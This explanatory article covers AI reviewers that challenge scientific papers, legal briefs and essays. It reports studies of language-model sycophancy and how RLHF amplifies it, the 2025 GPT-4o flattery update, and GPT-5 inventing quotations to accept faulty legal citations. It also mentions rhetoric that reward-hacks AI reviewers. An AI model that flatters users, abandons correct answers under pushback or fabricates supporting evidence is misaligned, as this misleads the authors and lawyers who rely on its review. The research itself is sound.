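# AI Reviewers That Challenge the Work They Check

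## Why models agree with authors, and what friction is meant to change

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads work such as a scientific paper or a legal brief and comments on it before other people rely on it. Language models tend to praise what users show them, so some researchers and companies build reviewers that look for faults instead.

Suppose an author hands in this paragraph: "Forty people with insomnia took the supplement for a month. Thirty of them (75%) slept better at the end. The supplement improves sleep." An agreeable reviewer calls the paragraph clear and suggests a smoother last sentence. A challenging reviewer objects that everyone took the supplement, so nobody can tell whether the thirty would have slept better anyway. It also objects that the percentage is wrong. The missing comparison group is a real flaw that leaves the conclusion unsupported. The percentage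 is correct, since thirty is 75% of forty, but the author still has to check it.

Here, friction means anything a reviewer does that makes an author stop, answer or reconsider before going on. Justified and unjustified objections both cause friction, but only justified ones help. It is fairly easy to make a reviewer object more. Making it better at telling sound work from unsound work is a different task, and a reviewer that only objects more can look a lot like one that judges better.

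AI reviewers that agree too readily show sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise its user beyond what the evidence supports. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only where the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. By this definition, a reviewer can approve a sound paragraph without being sycophantic.

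### How training rewards agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran an early experiment close to the reviewing case. They asked five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for feedback on math solutions, arguments and poems. Then they asked again about the same texts, adding a line in which the user claimed to like the text, to dislike it, to have written it or not to have written it. The feedback became more positive when the user liked or had written the text, and more negative when the user disliked it. The assistants also often apologized when a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

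The usual explanation is that developers train assistants on human approval. They begin with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They fine-tune it on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Next, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score $r$. In the most common version, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

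$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Training can turn a slight preference for agreement among raters into a strong habit in the model, even if nobody wants flattery. Suppose a user holds a mistaken belief, and raters slightly favor an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the effect. In the idealized case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and then rescales, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ measures how strongly training favors high-reward answers. As an invented example, suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, and the model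 agrees with the mistaken user half the time before this stage. The reward model then scores agreement higher by $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41. At $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 and the model agrees 60% of the time. At $\beta = 5$, it multiplies them by $1.5^5$, about 7.6, and the model agrees 88% of the time.

The mechanism has two conditions. First, agreeing answers must score higher on average than correcting ones (at least when $\beta$ is small; at high values, a few extreme scores can determine the result). Second, the model must already give both kinds of answer, because this kind of training amplifies existing behavior. Shapira and colleagues tested the first condition by scoring 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts in which the user was wrong. Public reward models favored agreement on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts and correction on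 the rest. Picking the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large batches raised sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and lowered it on the others.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. Tests before the release had looked good, partly because the users who tried the model liked it.

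More recent measurements suggest that training on human approval explains only part of models' sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models, using three tests. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Human preferences also favor agreement less than the approval explanation requires. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers in three large collections of human judgments. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, but the margin ranged from 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points and was often largest where the user was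 right.

These results don't rule out human approval as a cause of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues studied three small models, and much of the fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had undergone preference training, so the small models may have picked up human raters' preference for agreement indirectly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data* (2026) found that a model can acquire sycophantic agreement from its preference data, depending on which teacher model generated that data, which makes this indirect route more plausible. Sharma and colleagues also found in 2023 that sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

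Part of the disagreement may come from treating deference to a stated claim and giving way to an objection as the same behavior. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions. When a prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every base model shifted towards B, and shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from someone unreliable. When the user only objected after the model had answered, base models mostly kept their answer, while every version with later training dropped it more often than its base did. (Yang and colleagues saw base models give way a great deal under pushback, but their rebuttals escalated to arguments and citations, which a bare "Are you sure?" lacks.) A reviewer probably needs protection against both behaviors, because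 manuscripts are full of confident claims by people with credentials, and authors argue back. If deference to such claims comes from the base model, leaving out the approval stage won't remove it.

Information about the user adds to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

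### From lenient reviews to mixed ones

The first large measurements of AI in peer review are consistent with AI assistants flattering authors. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) studied all 28,028 reviews at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Using software that detects machine-written text, they estimated that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of the reviews with AI help. These reviews scored papers 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale than human reviews of the same papers. The difference was small, but borderline papers with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those without one.

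The software could not show what those reviewers had used the AI for, which probably matters. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at another large conference, ICML 2026, that randomly assigned some reviewers to a total ban on language models and others to a rule that allowed them for understanding the paper and polishing text. The two groups' average scores differed by 0.01. But the permissive rule forbade reviewers to let a model judge the paper, and 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model anyway, so the trial is little help in determining how lenient a model is when it does the judging.

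Current models differ widely in how favorably they rate papers on their own. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues had six models rate the same 150 papers from 0 to 10. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave an average of 8.08 and rated 96% of the papers a weak accept or better. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an average of 3.95 and rated 7% a weak accept or better. The conference had accepted 27.4% of its submissions the year before, and none of the six models came close to that share. Effusive praise also persists. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution", compared with 44 of 192 human reviews.

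Some recent AI reviewers are instead too harsh, even on work that experts rate highly. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) reports that the OpenAI and Claude models in its comparison gave comparatively low ratings to the papers ICLR had picked for talks, its top category. Severity also depends on the instructions. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, switched five AI reviewers from a standard prompt to a strict one, scores fell by 1.36 points on average. A low score from an AI reviewer may therefore reflect the model or the prompt as well as the paper.

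### Acted and authentic dissent

People arranged for disagreement long before language models existed. A committee that agrees too easily can appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the favored plan regardless of their own opinion. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues asked whether this works as well as having a member who really disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Participants decided how much compensation to award in a case after reading arguments from other group members, which the experimenters had scripted. Two of these members sided with the participant, who favored a low sum. In some groups a third, person B, argued for a high one. The experimenters presented B either as sincerely holding that opinion or as playing devil's advocate at their request, but B's arguments were identical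 in both versions. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

The advocate mostly prompted people to reinforce the view they already had. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) followed this up in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* with three kinds of advocate: one the group knew agreed with the assigned position, one it knew disagreed, and one whose opinion it didn't know. This time the researchers judged the groups by the number and quality of their solutions. Groups with a sincere dissenter did better than groups with any of the three advocates.

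In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's reason is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. One interpretation is that a sincere objection shows that someone looked at the plan and wasn't convinced, and a good answer might still convince them. An appointed advocate would object to any plan and keep objecting after any answer, so the mere fact that they object is no evidence that something is wrong.

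Acted dissent can still help, though. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a messy planning task and compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which a group sets a plan against a counter-plan built on opposite assumptions. The groups with an advocate developed better assumptions and spent longer on their plans. The study had no sincere dissenters for comparison.

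A language model told to be skeptical is much like the appointed devil's advocate, and authors who know about the instruction may discount its objections in the same way. Whether they do is an open question, since Nemeth's participants believed they were dealing with people. In the interview, Nemeth says that a lone challenger frees a group's thinking even when the challenger is wrong. Wrong objections are less useful to an author with a deadline, so the number of them matters.

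### Counting right and wrong objections

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 claims, 50 of which contain an error. It either flags each claim by objecting to it or lets it pass.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real error | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, which other fields call recall or sensitivity, is the share of real errors that the reviewer flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. A false alarm is an objection to something sound, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of the reviewer's objections that identify real errors, here 40 of 135, or about 30%.

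So this reviewer bothers only one sound claim in ten, and yet 70% of its flags are wrong. Both figures are correct. The false-alarm rate divides the 95 false alarms by all the sound claims, and the share of wrong flags divides the same 95 by all the flags. They come apart because sound claims outnumber faulty ones by nineteen to one. If $p$ is the share of items with an error, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

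$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

If half of the 1,000 claims are faulty and $d$ and $f$ are unchanged, the same reviewer raises 400 correct flags and 50 false alarms, so its precision rises to 89%. A reviewer that seems reliable on rough drafts can therefore raise mostly false alarms on polished ones.

Volume has a similar effect, as conferences have found when trying to detect AI-written reviews. Kim and colleagues cite a study that tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews. According to that study, a detector that is rarely wrong would still falsely accuse hundreds of reviewers at a large conference. For example, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of 50,000 human-written reviews would produce 500 false accusations.

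The threshold is how much doubt a reviewer needs before it objects. With a lower threshold, the reviewer in the table might flag 46 of the 50 errors, but also 285 of the 950 sound claims. Detection would rise to 92%, but precision would drop to 14%. Someone who looked only at the errors caught would call this an improvement. Discrimination is how well the reviewer separates sound from unsound work, whatever its threshold. A reviewer with better discrimination could catch those 46 errors with only 95 false alarms.

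One common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a reviewer ranks a randomly chosen faulty item as worse than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reviewer scores 1. Subtracting two points from every score doesn't change the AUC, so harshness alone can't improve it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) applies the measure to 8,015 ICLR papers that had both human and AI reviews. Human scores separated accepted from rejected papers with an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for AI scores. This tests the scores against the conference's decisions, which themselves draw on reviews and are only a rough stand-in for whether a paper is sound. Among the six reviewers that Leysen and colleagues tested, the correlation between any two models' rankings of the papers was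 between 0.15 and 0.66. The models disagreed about which papers were better as well as about how strict to be, so they can't all have been discriminating well.

Researchers often measure a reviewer's detection rate with a planted-error test, in which they insert known errors into real documents and count how many the reviewer finds. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) describes an early example by Liu and Shah in 2023. Their model found about half of the errors planted in short papers, but when asked which of two abstracts was better, it chose wrongly more than half the time.

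Planted errors are less useful for measuring false alarms. When the reviewer flags something nobody planted, a person has to check whether it is a false alarm or a real mistake the authors missed. Precision also depends on whether the checker gives credit for nitpicks, which are correct but too minor to be worth the author's time. If 20 of the 40 correct flags in the table had been nitpicks, a strict checker would put the reviewer's precision at 15% (20 of 135 flags) and a lenient one at 30% (40 of 135).

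## The forms an objection can take in science, law and editing

How much work an objection causes, even a wrong one, depends partly on the form in which the author gets it. The complaint that the supplement study had no comparison group, for example, could take any of these forms:

| Form | What the author sees | What the author has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Written list | "Everyone took the supplement, so the study can't show that it works." | Nothing. The author can fix the problem, dispute it or skip it. |
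| Question | "How do you know the thirty wouldn't have slept better anyway?" | Work out what is wrong, if anything is. |
| Played opponent | "This study proves nothing. A sugar pill could have produced the same result." | Find an answer that would hold up against a real opponent. |
| Gate | The same question, with advice on fixing the study locked behind it | Write a reply before getting the advice. |

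### Written lists

A written list of objections is the most familiar form, since human referees write one too. The AI system that reviewed papers for the AAAI-26 conference produced written reviews. Lawyers have narrower tools for checking briefs, the written arguments that each side gives a court. Colantuono (2025), a practicing lawyer, uses two of them on opponents' briefs. Clearbrief lists the authorities that a brief cites and indicates how faithfully the brief describes each one. Westlaw's Quick Check marks bad authorities and cases that courts may soon overrule, and lists relevant authorities that the brief omits. A lawyer can check most of these objections by opening the relevant document, but Colantuono still advises reading the key cases in full.

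Other products challenge the argument itself. Thomson Reuters says a lawyer can upload a document to CoCounsel, its AI assistant, and get an analysis of the arguments and likely counterarguments, with references to Westlaw. *Appellate Brief*, the company's guide for law students, describes a similar tool that flags possible misstatements of law in a draft. Both descriptions come from the vendor rather than from test results.

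In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models review contracts. They had a language model plant flaws in real contracts to produce more than 7,500 altered documents. The flaws included vague wording, missing terms and misused definitions. Some contradicted another part of the contract, and others conflicted with the law. In the simplest test, a model had to say yes or no when asked whether a contract contained a discrepancy.

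Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 90 to 96% of the altered contracts in the larger of two collections, but its precision was only about 49%. The published figures for one type of flaw (92% detection, 49% precision, 48% accuracy) roughly imply that, out of every 1,000 contracts, about 495 were altered. The model flagged about 454 of those and about 479 of the 505 unaltered ones. Its false-alarm rate was therefore about 95%, slightly higher than its detection rate. The model could not tell altered contracts from unaltered ones on this test, and a program that flagged every contract would have done about as well.

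Some of those false alarms may have been justified, because real contracts contain vague and inconsistent wording that nobody planted, and the test counts every flag on an unaltered contract as wrong. The test also asks for a single yes or no about a whole contract, which is an odd thing to ask of a reviewer. In a harder test, the models had to point to the faulty passages and explain the problem. Adding one worked example to the prompt made them miss fewer planted flaws but also flag more passages where nobody had planted one, which looks like a lower threshold for flagging. Other models, acting as judges, gave the explanations around 4 out of 5 for clarity but at most 2.6 for completeness. Where a flaw broke a law, even the best model named the right law less than 14% of the time.

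The four models in that study are now old. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a newer test that is closer to a lawyer's job. A model gets a scenario and one clause from the other side, and must list the risks for the client, suggest points to negotiate and rewrite the clause. Claude Opus 5.5 then grades the answer against three to six points from the official commentary on the contract. A model that the developers had trained to spot planted problems covered only 24% of these points. The commentary was mostly about consequences for startups, such as how a clause might affect a later sale of the company, and the training did not carry over to those consequences. So a good score on a planted-error test may be weak evidence that a model raises the objections a client needs.

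LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) is a vendor's own comparison of 11 AI systems, based on 3,282 head-to-head reviews. Such comparisons can show which of two reviews a judge prefers, but not how many of the objections in either review are right.

A written list can help people even when they have to check every item. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for courts that must decide whether a plaintiff can win because the defendant never responded. The assistant gives a recommendation on each of a fixed set of legal requirements, with citations to the case file. In a controlled study with 66 law students, it cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%, with the biggest gains on requirements that involved searching many documents. This task is easier than open-ended criticism because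 the law already defines what to look for.

Editors challenge a text's structure and claims as well as its prose, and a general-purpose model can do some of this. *The most valuable AI contribution is the quality of the challenge* describes how Rowe gave Claude a draft article on AI in health professions education and asked for its thoughts. The draft proposed seven principles under the acronym ACADEMIC. Claude objected that two of them were there only to complete the acronym, and that the methods section misnamed the paper's type of analysis. Rowe dropped the acronym but kept a principle that Claude had advised cutting, moving the case for it from the findings to the discussion. Rowe writes that having to explain the disagreement sharpened the argument.

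Claude challenged the work less in one exchange. Rowe worried that fifteen years of experience had steered the analysis towards conclusions Rowe already held. Claude answered that qualitative researchers regard such experience as a strength, provided the paper discloses it. Disclosure helps readers, but it doesn't settle whether the experience steered the analysis. A tougher reviewer might have suggested that someone else repeat the analysis. This account also comes from one author, covers one paper and includes no measurements.

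### Questions

An objection can take the form of a question, which leaves the author to find the problem. Lawyers practice answering such questions before an appeal in a moot court, where colleagues or former judges play the bench. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had language models play individual justices of the US Supreme Court. A model received the facts of a case, the legal question, the argument so far and the name of the justice who would speak next, then produced that justice's next question. Some versions could also search the case's filings and look up the justice's past votes.

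To see whether the simulators raised the right issues, the researchers took 30 stretches of real argument and had each simulator respond to the lawyer's opening statement three times as each of the nine justices. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the issues that came up in the real argument. When an issue counted only if the questions dealt with every part of it, the best simulator reached 41%. The study reports these detection rates but has no matching count of questions that would have wasted the lawyer's time.

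The researchers also planted ten kinds of flaw in the lawyers' answers. The best models challenged more than 80% of the flaws in seven of the kinds, but all the models struggled with flaws involving numbers and sampling, which come up constantly in scientific papers. Every answer contained a flaw, so the test can't show how often the models would challenge a sound one. The researchers also didn't try the simulators on lawyers preparing a case, so it is unknown whether the questions help anyone argue better.

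Questions can be false alarms too. One model, gpt-oss-120b, often mixed up which side the lawyer represented, and its questions then made no sense. Most bad questions are harder to recognize. "Why did you ignore the 2019 ruling?" is a false alarm if the brief discusses the ruling on page six, but "Have you considered the strongest opposing view?" fits almost any draft, so it is hard to call right or wrong. This makes precision harder to measure for questions than for statements.

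Lawve AI's *Oral Argument* describes a tool that, according to its developer, predicts three to seven questions from each judge and follows up relentlessly. It is also said to point out when the lawyer is reciting a prepared line and record which questions the lawyer couldn't answer well.

### Played opponents

Unlike a questioner, an opponent always wants the argument to fail. Some science tools, such as the debate mode of the CMU Paper Reviewer, play the opponent, but the role suits law better because a brief will face a real opponent anyway.

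Opposing Counsel Review is a free set of instructions that a lawyer can give to an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT. Larissa Meredith-Flister, a London solicitor, wrote it as a personal project. She says in Legal Futures' *Solicitor builds AI adversary designed to dismantle legal arguments* that colleagues tend to be too polite to challenge a lawyer's thinking. The lawyer enters a draft submission, a witness statement or other legal reasoning. In *Opposing Counsel*, Meredith-Flister tells the model to respond as a senior lawyer whose job is to defeat the argument. The model begins with the best way to do that, then restates the argument without its rhetoric to expose the assumptions. Next it sets out lines of attack, such as missing evidence or faulty reasoning about causes, and describes how a skeptical judge would react. It finishes with three to five short points for use in court and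 a section on what the argument obscures.

Meredith-Flister gave Legal Futures an example from competition law. A submission argues that a company with 60% of the market abused its position by signing exclusive deals with big retailers. The tool would object that the submission never defines the market (with a broader definition, the company might not be dominant) or proves that rivals couldn't reach customers some other way. These are good objections, but they illustrate what the tool should find and don't come from a recorded run.

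The model must not invent cases or facts, and its criticisms must be precise enough to defend. The instructions also forbid it to praise the argument or balance the criticism. Finally, it must check whether the author would find the critique uncomfortable to read, and sharpen it if not. This is a poor test for a sound argument, because an honest critique of a strong draft might leave its author comfortable, and the model would then have to make it harsher. The model can leave out a heading that adds nothing, but it has no option to conclude that the argument holds up.

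The evidence that the tool works is thin. Serhan Handani planted flaws in an outline argument for an invented commercial dispute, then ran the tool on it. Meredith-Flister reports in *Opposing Counsel Skill Stress-Tested* that the tool found the main structural weakness, some consumer-style fairness rules the outline had omitted, and a contradiction Handani wasn't sure it would catch. This is the maker's summary of a single trial, and it includes no count of false alarms.

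False alarms seem to have bothered at least one developer. In *sustainable-opposing-counsel-review*, Chandler offers a modified version that writes an unrestrained attack, applies the same instructions to that attack, and cuts whatever wouldn't survive a reply. By Chandler's description, it removes attacks on facts that the lawyer's own side has conceded, guesses about motives, trick points with innocent explanations, exaggerations and padding. The final attack has at most five main points. Chandler gives no figures on how well the cutting works, but the list is a fair guide to what can go wrong when a model is told only to attack.

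### Gates

A gate holds back something the author wants until the author responds to an objection. *Prober.ai* (Bi, Wei and Zhou, 2026) describes one for students writing argumentative essays. It has two main steps, challenge and unlock, and the student writes a defense between them.

In the challenge step, the student submits an essay and picks one of two characters for the model, GPT-5.6, to play. "Reviewer #2", named after academic jokes about harsh referees, ignores grammar and style. It asks four questions, one each about the main claim, the reasoning that links the evidence to it, opposing views and the scope of the argument. "Confused Reader" is an intelligent outsider who asks the student to clear up a confusing term or a leap in logic, and invites them to think of other explanations. Neither character may rewrite the essay or call it "weak" or "unclear".

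Bi and colleagues chose questions partly because a 2021 study by Latifi and colleagues found that students' arguments improved more when classmates asked questions than when they gave ordinary feedback.

The student then writes a defense. Before GPT-5.6 sees it, a simple program gives it a score from 0 to 4 by checking for:

- filler such as "idk" or "not sure"
- a length of at least 18 words
- a word or phrase that signals reasoning, such as "because", "therefore" or "this shows"
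- relevance, which it measures by how many words the defense shares with the question and the passage in question

If the defense falls short, the student gets a hint, such as to add the "because". After two hints, any attempt of at least ten words that isn't filler leads to more detailed guidance. If the defense passes the program's checks, GPT-5.6 also checks it and can still hold the student back for answering the wrong point. In the unlock step, the student gets a suggestion of under 130 words and a short writing tip. The instructions forbid a replacement paragraph.

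A student could pass the program's checks without thinking. Asked how the evidence about sensors supports the claim that driverless cars reduce accidents, the student could write, "The evidence about sensors supports my claim that driverless cars reduce accidents because it shows that driverless cars with sensors have fewer accidents." This answer has 23 words, a "because" and plenty of shared vocabulary, but it only repeats the claim. GPT-5.6 might catch this, but at this point it mainly checks for answers to the wrong question, and this one is on topic. Students can also paste the question into another chatbot and copy the answer. Bi and colleagues write that effort "provably precedes support", but the checks show only that the student submitted some suitable text.

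The minimum word count can also block a student who has thought hard. A student might answer a good objection with "You're right. I have no evidence for that, so I'll cut it." That may be the best possible response, but the program would require a longer one because it has only 12 words.

Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested Prober.ai on students in a controlled study. They tried it on sample essays while building it and found that it rejected filler and one-word answers and accepted defenses with real reasoning. The software can log everything a student does for use in a future study.

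A bad objection does more harm when the writer has to respond to it before getting help. An author can skip a bad item on a list, but a student who gets a question based on a misreading has to write a defense before getting any help with that point. Prober.ai discards quotations that don't match the essay, which prevents one kind of misreading, but it doesn't filter out weak questions.

Thomson Reuters' *How AI is learning to work like a senior associate* describes a milder gate. Brief Builder, which drafts legal motions, pauses at four points for the lawyer to review the facts, the proposed arguments, the legal reasoning and the finished brief. The lawyer can accept, edit or remove any argument before drafting begins. By this description, which again comes from the vendor, a hurried lawyer could get past the pauses by accepting everything. But a lawyer who does read the arguments doesn't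 have to spend time writing defenses of them.

### Challenge and rudeness

A harsh manner is easy to mistake for a serious challenge. The simulated justices in Zhang and colleagues' study asked more combative questions, on the whole, than the real ones. Yet in a separate test, where the lawyer gave up the case and began arguing for the other side, the simulators objected less than 10% of the time. A real justice could hardly fail to remark on it. The models had the tone of tough questioners and still went along with a lawyer who had just abandoned the client. (They included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current models may do better.)

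Meredith-Flister's *Judicial First Impression* gives instructions for a companion to the hostile tool that reads a document as a busy judge would, without attacking it. It reports the document's strengths and weaknesses, what the document assumes without proof and what it would take to persuade the judge. Handani ran both tools on the same document. According to Meredith-Flister's *Judicial First Impression Tested in Practice*, they caught overlapping but distinct sets of problems, with the hostile tool going further on strategy and the judicial one on drafting defects.

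*Antagonistic AI* (Cai, Arawjo and Glassman, 2024) calls an AI system "antagonistic" if it works against the user in some way, including by being critical, interrupting or refusing to cooperate. The paper distinguishes three types. In adversarial antagonism, the system is the user's opponent in a game that only one of them can win. In argumentative antagonism, it opposes the user's ideas or beliefs. In personal antagonism, it attacks the user's behavior, appearance or character. A reviewer needs the argumentative type, and the personal type seems unlikely to improve a paper or brief.

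The design space for antagonistic AI has seven dimensions: the system's purpose, who takes part, how they interact, the medium, how the experience unfolds over time, the tone and the techniques. The eight groups of techniques are disagreement, personal criticism, breaking the usual rules of interaction, exerting power, breaking social norms, intimidation, manipulation and humiliation. Since tone and technique are separate dimensions, a system can oppose someone politely. Prober.ai's gate, for example, does not cooperate until the student has done some work, so it counts as antagonistic even if every message is friendly.

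This framework comes from the researchers' experiments with prompts and a two-hour workshop in which 17 people invented imaginary products. It describes what designers could build but provides little evidence about what works. One of the researchers regularly uses their "Debbie Downer" prompt, which makes a model harshly criticize any idea, and finds it helpful for brainstorming. But a model that criticizes every idea will also criticize good ones, and one of the researchers got the response "quitting smoking is a stupid idea" from an antagonistic model.

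The researchers also gave GPT-4 a full draft of their paper on antagonistic AI and asked it to be as antagonistic as possible. It objected that the draft took ethics too lightly and had no evidence that antagonistic AI benefits anyone. It also compared the researchers to a child jumping into a mud puddle. They felt defensive at first, then revised the paper. The two objections would have been just as useful without this comparison, although the researchers did find that humor made harsh comments easier to take. Revision alone could not fully answer the second objection, and the finished paper still presents no rigorous test of the benefits.

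Cai and colleagues set consent, context and framing as conditions for using antagonism responsibly. Consent means that users opt in after a thorough briefing and can stop at any moment. Users who agree to harsh criticism of their ideas haven't agreed to attacks on their identity. A solicitor who installs Opposing Counsel Review has clearly opted in, but a student whose teacher assigns Prober.ai may not have.

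Context covers the user's state of mind and circumstances. The same criticism can help someone one day and hurt them the next, so the researchers want designers to ask users whether they are ready for it, even if the software also tries to estimate their mood.

Framing means explaining what the system is for and how it will behave, or presenting the criticism through a role or story. Opposing Counsel Review uses a courtroom role, which probably makes the attacks feel less personal. But a role that makes criticism easier to take may also make it easier to dismiss, as with the devil's advocates in Nemeth's experiment.

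## Asking for skepticism in the prompt

The easiest way to make a reviewer more skeptical is to ask for skepticism in the prompt. A prompt can set an attitude ("you are a harsh reviewer"), tell the model that the work contains errors, or list things for it to check. Any of these can produce more objections. To find out whether a prompt helps the reviewer tell flawed work from sound work or only makes it quicker to object, researchers have to give it sound work too and count the false alarms. Few studies do this, and one of the most informative comes from law.

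### A test with real citations

American lawyers and judges support a statement about the law by citing an earlier case, often down to the page. In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Anyone can catch a made-up case by looking it up in a database, but it takes more work to notice that a real case doesn't support the statement. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether language models can catch this second kind of error.

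Verma collected citations from court opinions and legal briefs, kept those that offered a case as direct support for a legal claim, and treated them as sound. Verma then made faulty copies at three levels of difficulty:

- Easy: a case from an unrelated document replaces the cited case.
- Medium: another case cited nearby in the same document replaces it. This was possible only for the court opinions.
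- Hard: the case stays the same, but the page number changes.

A model received the paragraph and the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page. It had to say whether the citation supported the claim, and why. In the hard version, the wrong page usually concerned the same dispute and often the same area of law, so the model couldn't judge the citation by topic alone.

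Three legal analysts labeled 23 citations from each collection without seeing Verma's labels. They agreed with those labels 88% of the time for the opinions and 84% for the briefs. So a few of the "faulty" citations probably support their claims, and a few of the "sound" ones, which Verma trusted the judges and lawyers to have gotten right, probably don't.

Verma tested thirteen models, all older than today's leading ones. One of them, GPT-5.4, ran both with and without extended reasoning, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. Every configuration flagged at least 93% of the easy errors. Detection of the hard errors fell to 37–61% in the opinions and 52–83% in the briefs.

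GPT-4o caught the most hard errors in the opinions (60.6%) but also flagged 34.9% of the sound citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest (36.5%) but flagged only 4.1% of the sound citations. By the measure calculated below, GPT-4o was one of the three worst configurations at telling hard errors from sound citations, so detection rates alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a model.

GPT-5 often gave false reasons for accepting a faulty citation. One passage quoted the rule that "statements must be analyzed in context" and cited page 364 of a securities case about a Trump casino. Verma changed the page to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation, wrote that the case "explicitly says" much the same thing, and supplied a quotation that isn't on page 371.

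About two-thirds of the hard errors that GPT-5 missed came with a claim of this kind. In 92% of the misses where the passage contained a verbatim quotation, the quoted words were not on the cited page, so a simple text search would have found the problem.

Verma's explanation is that the models match topics instead of checking claims. GPT-5 may also have recalled the right page from its training data, since these are published opinions. Either way, a lawyer who read the model's reason would think it had checked the page.

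### What the stricter prompt changed

Verma then wrote a stricter prompt to address these failures. The original prompt already favored rejection, with an instruction that ambiguous or indirect support generally means a citation is not on point. The stricter version added three checks. The model had to confirm that any quoted words appeared in the text it was given, and reject the citation if they didn't. It also had to judge the cited page rather than the case as a whole, and check whether that page supported the specific claim rather than just discussing the same area of law. Verma added an example of a wrong page from the right case, and told the models not to claim that a page "expressly states" something unless they could find those words or a close paraphrase.

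In the court opinions, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning went from detecting 48.5% of the wrong pages to 66.3%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 15.6% to 22.6%. Claude Opus 4.6's detection rate rose 15 points and its false-alarm rate rose one point. Gemini 2.5 Flash's detection rate rose almost 19 points, but its false-alarm rate tripled, from 11.9% to 36.4%. Both rates rose for all fourteen configurations in both collections. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models "more skeptical overall, not more selective."

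The rising rates don't prove this on their own, since both can also rise when a lower threshold comes with better discrimination. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two. It assumes that faulty citations arouse more doubt on average than sound ones, but that the two groups overlap. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in units of the groups' spread. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formula:

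$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

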